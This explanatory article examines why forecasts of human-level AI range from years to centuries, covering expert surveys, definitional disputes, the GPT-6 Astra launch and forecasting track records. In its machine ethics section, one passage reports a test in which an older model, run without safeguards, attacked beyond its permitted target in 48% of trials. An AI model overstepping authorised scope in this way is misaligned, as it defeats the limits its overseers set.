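# Why human-level artificial intelligence is judged decades or centuries away, and whether moral machines can be designed in the meantime

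## What counts as human-level AI, and what counts as a moral machine

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI), commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would be a machine that can do mental work in all fields about as well as people do. Experts disagree about its exact definition and about when it will arrive. Many researchers and philosophers have put it decades or centuries away. Others expect it within a few years, and in September 2026 the president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said he personally believed it had arrived.

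Machines already make choices that affect people, and some designers want those choices to take moral considerations into account. If moral judgement needs the whole range of human mental abilities, moral machines have to wait for human-level AI, and a forecast that it will arrive in the 2100s is a reason to put the work aside. The forecast hardly matters if moral judgement needs much less than that.

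### Language models and what they can do

Most of the recent evidence concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During pre-training, developers run text through the model, and at each point it assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. More exactly, it lowers the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the true next word, so a confident wrong guess is penalized heavily. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that predicting the next word is a special sort of task because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world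 as well as grammar.

Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favor the kind of output that scored well. Developers then connect the model to tools such as a browser or a code editor and let it take many steps in a row. People usually call the resulting system an agent. The weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so the agent has to keep whatever it learns during a job in its working text or in notes.

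In December 2026, the strongest models do much skilled computer work on their own. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, operates browsers, spreadsheets and design software directly, writes and tests programs, and can find unknown security flaws in well-defended systems. It also helped prove a new result on the gaps between prime numbers, one of two described in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. It performs less consistently on long office jobs.

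### Definitions that move the date

The most quoted forecasts come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. Its questions about human-level performance took two forms, one about tasks and one about occupations. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly poll of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters, uses a narrower definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives that definition and the panel's answers from spring 2026.

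In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it starts with and how much experience it gets. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests based on this idea, uses it to set a threshold for AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Definition | What has to be true | Even odds by |
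|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | For every occupation, it is possible to build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
| AGI, expert panel (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*) | A system on sale beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
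| AGI as learning efficiency (ARC Prize) | A system can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | no forecast attached |

The forecasts in the top two rows come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. This is odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, so FAOL ought to come at about the same time as HLMI or earlier. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The gap has exceeded sixty years in every round of the survey, not only in 2023. In the first round, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported in 2017, researchers gave full automation an even chance of arriving within 122 years.

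Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the gap but do not know the cause. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may make people more cautious. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but forgotten it when they read "tasks". Or they may have forecast adoption instead of feasibility. On any of these explanations, a large part of the seventy-year gap comes from how respondents read the questions, and very little from what they believe about machines.

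So a writer who says that experts expect human-level AI around 2047 and another who says 2116 can both cite the same survey correctly. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* points out that the earlier date gets far more publicity. It pools the two questions, makes some other changes of method, and gets a median of 2073. This is probably a fairer headline than either date alone, but it doesn't explain why the two questions get such different answers.

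The expert panel's definition avoids part of the trouble by leaving out physical work, so nobody has to guess when a robot will rewire a house. It also fixes the human standard at 2025 performance, so the bar does not rise as workers get better with AI. The definition is demanding in other respects, because the 90th-percentile professional is much better than the typical one and the cost cap excludes systems that do the work too expensively. The panel's 2050 is hard to compare with the survey's 2047 because different people gave the two answers, more than two years apart, about different things.

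Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Suppose two chess players are equally strong, but one needed a thousand games to reach that level and the other needed ten million. By Chollet's measure the first is much more intelligent (assuming they started with the same built-in knowledge), because skill is "merely the output of the process of intelligence". A machine could outperform every professional in the panel's definition and still score poorly on this measure if it needed a vast number of examples to learn each skill. Chollet does not present this as the only correct definition.

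### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

Whether Astra counts as human-level depends on which row of the table one applies. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. By that measure, it learns a new game at least as efficiently as people do. Its results on professional work are weaker. OpenAI reports 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use. Neither is the panel's own measure, but such scores are hard to reconcile with beating a top-decile professional at nine tasks in ten in every desk occupation.

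Even the pass on learning efficiency is open to dispute. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions inside the game, while Chollet's definition also counts earlier experience, which for a language model includes an enormous amount of pre-training text. Joscha Bach, one of the first researchers to take up the term AGI, similarly complained to Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet first. ARC Prize considers the result a major milestone but does not call it AGI, pointing out that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the world outside them.

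OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was less reserved. He ended the launch briefing on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He said AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he once predicted (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*) took that as an admission that the word had become marketing.

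Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports other reactions. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected people to soon find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that, without a stable definition of AGI and a way to measure against it, no benchmark score can show that a system has crossed into a new category. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

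Johnson's objection is the hardest to answer, because OpenAI has used more than one definition. Its 2018 charter refers to systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", as quoted in a short history of the term by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Elsewhere the company has written of systems "generally smarter than humans". The charter's definition at least suggests what evidence to look for, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch.

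Some people would date the arrival of AGI earlier than Brockman did. Agüera y Arcas argues that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, so on this view AGI arrived years ago. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI*, instead require the cognitive range of a well-educated adult, split into ten equally weighted abilities. In 2025 they scored GPT-5, then a leading model, at 57% and found severe gaps in its long-term memory.

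Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on learning efficiency or on a full profile of human abilities did not, and the economic ones could not settle it without evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result might well change the score for learning efficiency. Even so, two people can agree on everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it is AGI because they define the term differently.

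### How to read a timeline

A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, also called a timeline, should give a spread of probabilities over years. $F(t)$ is the probability that human-level AI has arrived by year $t$. The median is the year when $F(t)$ reaches 50%, so human-level AI is as likely to arrive before that year as it is to arrive later or never.

Grace and colleagues built such a curve by obtaining three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitting a smooth curve to each set of three, and averaging the curves. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, and the other half did the reverse. The two methods ought to give the same result, but the median for HLMI was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second.

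The spread of the forecasts can be more informative than the median. In the figures AI Impacts gives for HLMI, the probability reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% only in 2110. For FAOL, the corresponding years are 2051, 2110 and 2843. The 2843 date probably reflects the shape of the fitted curve more than anyone's considered opinion.

Some median dates are conditional. The expert panel's median answer was an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median date of 2050 assumes that they will. Multiplying the probabilities gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and, since the panel put 75% of the conditional probability before 2065, about 60% by then. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it treats the median answers of many people as one person's beliefs, but it makes the date later by most of a decade.

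The most likely single year is also different from the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) named their scenario *AI 2027* after the year they thought most likely, and later had to explain that their medians were somewhat later. A long tail of late possibilities usually puts the median after the most likely year.

"Decades away" is therefore ambiguous. It may report a median, which leaves plenty of room for an early arrival. The same researchers who gave HLMI even odds by 2047 gave it a 10% chance by 2027. It may instead set a minimum, which takes much more confidence. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that AGI will neither exist nor be imminent on that date. Part of its evidence was that AI models did poorly on the early ARC-AGI tests, which is no longer true. And sometimes "decades" or "centuries" is a polite way of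 saying never, from someone who thinks that current methods lead nowhere or that the goal is impossible. A survey median cannot refute that position, which has to be judged on its arguments.

### Machine ethics

Machine ethics, or moral machine design, is the field that tries to build machines whose choices take moral considerations into account. Designers could build a care robot to weigh a patient's wish to skip a dose of medicine against the harm of skipping it, without giving the robot any general grasp of ethics. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen call such limited competence functional morality, as opposed to the full moral agency of an adult who can justify moral judgements and answer for them. The field overlaps with alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or users intend, but an aligned system can still act immorally. In one alignment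 test, OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Because the test measures whether a model stays within bounds, a model could pass it every time while working for someone with terrible aims.

Definitions of human-level AI largely leave out moral judgement. Johnson complains in Information Age that the charter's economic definition favours productivity over ethical judgement, care and responsibility. The HLMI question has a similar gap because it excludes any part of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a member of a jury. Machines could therefore reach HLMI even if nobody would let one help decide a verdict. The definitions also don't rule out a machine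 far below human level that handles the moral side of one narrow job well. Inferring a date for moral machines from a date for human-level AI therefore needs a further premise about how much general intelligence moral judgement requires.

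## What researchers and forecasters say when asked for a date

Researchers have been putting dates on human-level AI for more than fifty years. In 1973 Donald Michie, a founder of AI research in Britain, published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked on machine intelligence or in related areas. He asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Almost nobody expected it in under twenty years, and the rest were split fairly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and longer.

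Four decades later, in 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts, and 170 people replied. The median respondent put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 50% by some time between 2040 and 2050, and at 90% by 2075. Müller and Bostrom defined this as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a much easier target than HLMI in the later AI Impacts surveys. Their sample also leaned towards enthusiasts, since the largest group of respondents was people who had attended conferences on AGI.

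### Three rounds of the same questions

The AI Impacts surveys are more useful for following opinion over time, because Grace and colleagues kept the questions almost identical. In 2016 and 2022 they wrote to people who had recently published at either of two leading AI conferences, and in 2023 they widened the pool to five leading conferences and a leading journal.

| Round | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI by | Even odds of FAOL by |
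|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers' even-odds date for HLMI has drawn closer, contrary to the old joke that human-level AI always stays the same distance away. It was 45 years off in the 2016 survey, 38 years off in 2022 (2060), and 24 years off in 2023 (2047). The obvious explanation for the last jump is ChatGPT, which came out between the second and third surveys. The new venues probably don't explain it, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions.

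The other answers did not change in the same way. Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 particular tasks, such as folding laundry, coding a payment website from scratch, or writing a new song that listeners can't tell from a real one by Taylor Swift. Thirty-two of these tasks appeared in both 2022 and 2023. Their even-odds dates moved earlier by one year on average, though 11 of them moved later. Of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. Some of this was unavoidable, because if people expected a task within five years in 2016 and still thought it undone in 2023, its date had to move. Even so, over those seven years researchers moved the date for machines doing everything 14 years earlier, while moving the dates for most of the specific tasks later.

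This suggests that respondents are reporting a general sense of how fast the field is moving, rather than adding up how long each remaining step will take. In 2023, the field felt like it was moving fast. That general sense can still be right.

The FAOL date is even less steady. It moved 28 years later between the first two rounds, then 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, in little more than a year. Anyone who quotes 2116 as the profession's considered view should probably also mention the previous year's figure.

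Katja Grace, who led the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a fourth round took place in 2024. But when Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND early in 2026, the 2023 round was still the latest large survey available to them (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). The most quoted expert date therefore comes from answers given in October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old.

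### From 1,714 answers to one year

No respondent wrote "2047". Grace and colleagues calculated it from 1,714 separate answers, and the method matters enough to go through.

Someone might give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. To get a full curve from these three points, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves whose shape depends on two numbers, $k$ and $\theta$. If $t$ is the number of years after the survey, the curve is

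$$G(t; k, \theta) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)} \int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1} e^{-x}\, dx,$$

where $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve level off at 1. For each person they chose the $k$ and $\theta$ that brought the curve closest to the three points, by minimizing the sum of squared gaps in probability, $\sum_{i=1}^{3} (p_i - G(t_i; k, \theta))^2$. They then averaged all the curves at every year:

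$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} G(t; k_j, \theta_j).$$

The headline date is the year when $\bar{F}$ reaches one half.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts, found that bad fits tended to match two points and largely miss the third. One respondent gave an occupation or task a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which overstates the respondent's odds by a factor of hundreds. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma with curves that match all three points, however, the combined result hardly changed.

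Averaging the forecasts has a much larger effect. Suppose one expert gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2045 and another gives it 10%. The average is 50%, so 2045 becomes the even-odds date, although neither expert thinks the odds are even. Something like this happened with FAOL. When Adamczewski plotted the individual probabilities for 2080 and for 2100, they formed two big clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. The date of 2116 falls between the two groups, and I doubt many people in either would give it as their own forecast.

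Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be worse. Among respondents asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach even odds, the median answer was 20 and the mean was 1,310, because a few gave enormous numbers. For FAOL the mean was about 784,000 years. Adamczewski prefers the median curve, which a handful of extreme answers can't shift much, but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. With the two questions pooled, the median curve reaches 20% in 2048 and 80% in 2103, which makes an early arrival less likely than the averaged HLMI curve does. A minority of confident optimists raises the average in the early years. Asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years, respondents gave a median of 10% but a mean of 18%.

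### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) randomly assigned some participants the HLMI question and others the FAOL question. The 69-year gap between the two dates is therefore a difference between two random samples of the same profession who were asked nearly the same thing, and does not show that individual researchers contradict themselves. With samples this large, differences between the people are unlikely to explain the gap.

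The way the survey asked about FAOL may explain much of the gap between the FAOL and HLMI dates. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated and say when machines could do it. This makes people look for the hardest case, and full automation cannot come before the hardest case does. The HLMI respondents got no such prompt, although "every task" also has a hardest case. If this is the main cause, the later date could be the more carefully considered of the two, which is a problem for the many writers who quote only the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles citing the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only HLMI, and one gave both.

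Another possible cause, confusing feasibility with adoption, catches even specialists. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey question did not. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text under human direction, so the slip may not have started with a person.)

The other large effect was that asking for years gave a forecast of 17 years, while asking for probabilities gave 34. The raw answers show a similar gap without any curve fitting. The median respondent who was asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 20 years. The median respondent who was asked for probabilities gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

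The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022, so it is not a fluke of one survey round. One plausible reason is that people take the supplied numbers as a hint about what answer is sensible. If they are offered "40 years", they treat that as a reasonable horizon. If they are asked for the year by which the chance reaches 10%, they feel obliged to name one, even if they would put the chance by that year at 2% when asked directly.

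Together, the two effects make the answers strikingly unstable. Half of those asked how many years it would take for HLMI to be as likely as not said 20 or fewer. Half of those asked for the probability of FAOL within 50 years said 10% or less. Researchers were assigned to these questions at random. Adamczewski remarks that purists might say "expert opinion is undefined or unstable" here, and they would have a point, since many respondents probably had no date in mind before they opened the survey and worked one out from whatever the wording suggested. The commentator Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, headed a summary of the results "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

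Framing can change answers even more than this. In a 2023 survey on existential risk by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people gave a percentage. When they gave it as one chance in some number, with reference events such as lightning strikes for comparison, the median was one in 15 million. An effect that large is unlikely for AI dates, because very small probabilities are especially hard to express, but the result is a reason not to read much into the low end of anyone's curve.

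### The expert panel and its question

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the expert panel described earlier, which it set up to quantify the beliefs of experts and the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The dates for AGI come from the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Besides the 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and the conditional median of 2050, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, on the same condition as the median.

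The panel also includes superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting other kinds of events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they were given the same definition as the experts and gave the same 80%, but their median was 2047, three years earlier. This partly answers the worry that AI researchers know their field but forecast badly. However, a good record on elections and oil prices over a year or two may not carry over to a question about the middle of the century.

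Strictly, the panellists forecast when most of them will agree that AGI exists. The organisers worded the question this way because no instrument measures AGI, and a vote at least gives them a result to score the forecasts against.

The first wave included a similar question. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what share of panellists would then pick each scenario as the closest to what had happened. The average expert expected 23% to pick the rapid scenario. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but critics pointed out that the share of people expected to pick a scenario is different from the probability that it will happen. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The institute accepted the criticism and changed its wording.

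Critics also complained that the slow scenario was already very ambitious and that panellists had no option for anything less. In that scenario, AI handles about half of all freelance software jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and household robots make coffee and load dishwashers. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the closest match, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already come true. The critics thought it was close to AGI. If readers can disagree that much about a page of plain description, some of the disagreement in any forecast must be about what the words mean.

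The AGI question avoids the first mistake, because panellists give the probability of a majority and not the size of it. But the answer still mixes a forecast about machines with a forecast about people. Let $A$ be the event that a system meeting the definition exists before 2100, and $M$ the event that a majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists. Then

$$P(M) = P(A)\,P(M \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(M \mid \text{not } A).$$

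Someone who is 90% sure that such a system will exist, and 85% sure that most of the panel would then recognise it, should answer about 77% (assuming the panel would never agree by mistake). Panellists' confidence in the technology could therefore be higher than the published 80%, or lower if they expect their colleagues to agree too readily. The reactions to Astra suggest that agreement could come well after the capability, or before it. The forecast is also complicated by the fact that few of today's panellists will be around to vote in the 2090s.

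The definition of AGI also varies slightly. A footnote to the same results defines it as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher standard than the 90th-percentile professional in the question. Presumably the panellists answered the full question, but readers who see only the footnote will take 2050 to be a forecast for a more capable system.

Many of the experts seem to expect AI to transform society before it meets the panel's definition of AGI, or without ever meeting it. In the same wave, the organisers also asked how important AI will be in 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average the experts gave a 35% chance that it will rank with electricity as the technology of a century, 24% that it will rank with agriculture, and 11% that it will rank with the rise of humans. The last two add up to a 35% chance that AI will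 be at least as important as agriculture by 2040, while the experts' AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (a quarter of 80%). The comparison is loose because one set of figures is averages and the other medians.

These estimates are also rising slowly. Among experts who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the expected rank rose by 0.20 points on a scale where one point separates a technology of the decade from a technology of the century. Among superforecasters, it rose by 0.39 points. About three quarters of the people in the comparison stayed within a point of their earlier estimate.

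### Whether present methods will get there

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, is often quoted alongside these dates, though it did not produce one. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that in March 2025, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches, with more computing power, more data and larger models, would achieve AGI.

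This result shows that researchers expect the route to AGI to include something new. Sceptics cite it as evidence that AGI is far away, but it doesn't show how long researchers think the missing ideas will take to find. A researcher who expects one missing idea to turn up within two years can tick "very unlikely", and so can one who thinks a dozen are missing and will take a century. The result is compatible with the survey date of 2047 and with much earlier or later dates.

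How to read this result also depends on what counts as a current approach. By 2025 developers were already adding long stretches of reinforcement learning after pre-training. Some respondents will have seen this as more scaling and others as a new method, so if a system built this way reached AGI, both groups could claim to have been right. Still, three quarters is a large majority, and it counts against the confident claim that more computing power is enough to reach AGI. How much it counts depends on the respondents' reasons, which the percentage doesn't show.

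### Who answered, and what their opinion is worth

For *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), AI Impacts found working email addresses for 18,459 authors in 2023 and offered them $50 to take part. About 15% did. One reader objected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

The objection is fair, but AI Impacts has a reasonable reply to most of it. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, so few people can have quit because the questions annoyed them. Response rates also tend to fall as mailing lists grow. Surveys of more than 20,000 people typically get around 10%, and another large survey of AI researchers got 4%.

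Most of these checks, however, concerned the questions on human extinction, and the dates could have their own bias. Researchers with over a thousand citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person on the list. AI Impacts found that seniority barely changed opinions on extreme outcomes, but that is weak evidence about timelines. The clearest measured bias in the dates is towards later years. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who took theirs in North America in all three rounds, and they were less likely than average to respond. A perfectly representative survey might therefore give a slightly earlier year.

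The disagreement among those who did reply matters much more than any of this. In Adamczewski's pooled analysis for AI Impacts, the middle half of experts put the chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%. The graph that Grace and colleagues published has a narrow shaded band around the average curve, which shows how precisely they know the average, not the range of expert opinion. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

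The surveys measure this spread better than anything else, and it contradicts the common claims that experts agree human-level AI is centuries away or agree it is imminent. A minority does expect it to take centuries, at least for FAOL. Among those who gave years, about 15% put even odds of FAOL 200 years away or more. The equivalent figure for HLMI was 50 years.

The average of a large sample can still be wrong. Asking more people cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not an error they all share, such as judging the next thirty years by how exciting or dull the last one was. Sarma and colleagues are somewhat reassured that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, with the markets and models now centred on the 2030s. They treat these as independent methods, but I would give the agreement slightly less weight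 because everyone involved was watching the same chatbots improve. They also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so better definitions would remove only part of the disagreement.

In the FAQ, Grace calls the numbers rough estimates. She defends them mainly by arguing that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that a guess from thousands of informed people is often better than an unstated one from whoever is in charge. That seems right, but how far to trust the guess depends on the forecasters' record. Nobody can check a forecast for 2047 yet, but some of the dates they gave for smaller milestones have already passed.

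## How earlier forecasts compare with what happened

Forecasts about AI have erred in both directions. Experts have been predicting human-level AI for about seventy years, and it has never arrived on time. A common argument for distant dates is that the next such prediction therefore deserves strong skepticism, however good the reasons behind it. Since 2022, though, many forecasts have underestimated how quickly AI would progress.

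### Seventy years of missed dates

The field of artificial intelligence got its name from the proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. John McCarthy and his three co-authors thought ten people working for two months could make "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language. That was optimistic, but it was more modest than the promise people often attribute to them, which was to build intelligent machines in one summer.

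*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects some of the bolder forecasts that the pioneers soon made. In 1960 Herbert Simon declared that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". A year later Claude Shannon, who had co-written the Dartmouth proposal, expected something close to a science-fiction robot in ten or fifteen years. Marvin Minsky, another of the proposal's co-writers, later predicted that the whole problem would be solved within a generation. Governments and companies invested heavily while hopes were high and withdrew funding when progress stalled, first in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. When Mitchell finished a doctorate in 1990, job applicants were advised not to mention "artificial intelligence" on their applications.

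More recent forecasts concerned particular jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that checks prominent predictions against dated evidence, lists this one as missed. Mitchell also recalls that newspapers and car companies promised self-driving cars by 2020. One headline predicted that readers would become permanent back-seat drivers, and another article predicted ten million such cars on the road. Self-driving cars did eventually arrive in some places, and by October 2025 the driverless taxi company Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several cities, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*.

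*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 257 public predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, which the paper reduced to a single best-guess year for each prediction. More than a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts, and to those in predictions that had already failed.

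This is decent evidence that nobody had special insight into the date, but weaker evidence that AI researchers as a group are too optimistic, because the collection contains only people who chose to name a date in public. In Michie's 1973 poll, almost none of the working scientists expected adult-level machine intelligence within twenty years, and they were right. The even-odds date for HLMI in the 2023 survey was 24 years away, which is inside the suspicious cluster, but in 2016 it was much further off.

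On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published cautious, dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and he has scored them every New Year's Day since. For many events he gave only a "no earlier than" year, such as 2048 for a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog. His dates have held up well compared with the hype of 2018, especially for cars. However, a "no earlier than" forecast fails only if the event happens before that year, so Brooks gets credit for every year of slow progress and risks little if the real date is centuries off.

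### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of them concerned AI, and for each the institute checked what probability the forecasters had given to the actual outcome.

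Superforecasters had given a 9.3% probability to the result that AI systems achieved on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They had given 7.2% to the result on MMLU, which consists of exam questions from many subjects, and 20.1% to the result on QuALITY, which tests reading of long passages. The experts did better, at 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% respectively. The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in July 2025. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%.

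These four large errors are probably related, because the same advances in language models drove all four results. A forecaster who underestimated those advances would have been wrong on all four. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

The 2025 AI Digest survey drew a more enthusiastic group. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later helped compare the respondents' median forecasts with the outcomes.

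| Question, for the end of 2025 | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
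| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents forecast benchmark scores well, except on Cybench, but they underestimated revenue. Even those who thought AI might soon transform the world expected only about half of what the companies went on to earn. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that, taken naively, accurate benchmark forecasts from people who expect HLMI in 2030 suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. But respondents who expected it later scored about as well. A person can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think they are a poor guide to when machines will do everything, and nothing in the 2025 results counts against holding both views.

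Most forecasters in other groups also underestimated progress on benchmarks. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed eighteen months of forecasts, including his own. He joined the expert panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, a more bullish forecast than most panellists made. The actual score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

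Todd blames part of the error on reading the scores in percentage points. A more natural scale for a test is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of problems solved. This scale stretches out the ends, where gains in percentage points are small. Scores on FrontierMath rose from about −3.9 (2%) in late 2024 to −0.4 (40.7%) at the end of 2025, and to 2.8 (94%) nine months later. The second gain is much larger than the first in percentage points but about the same size in log-odds. A straight line through the first two points would have given roughly 96% for the end of 2026. This is hindsight, though, because the second point did not exist in August 2025.

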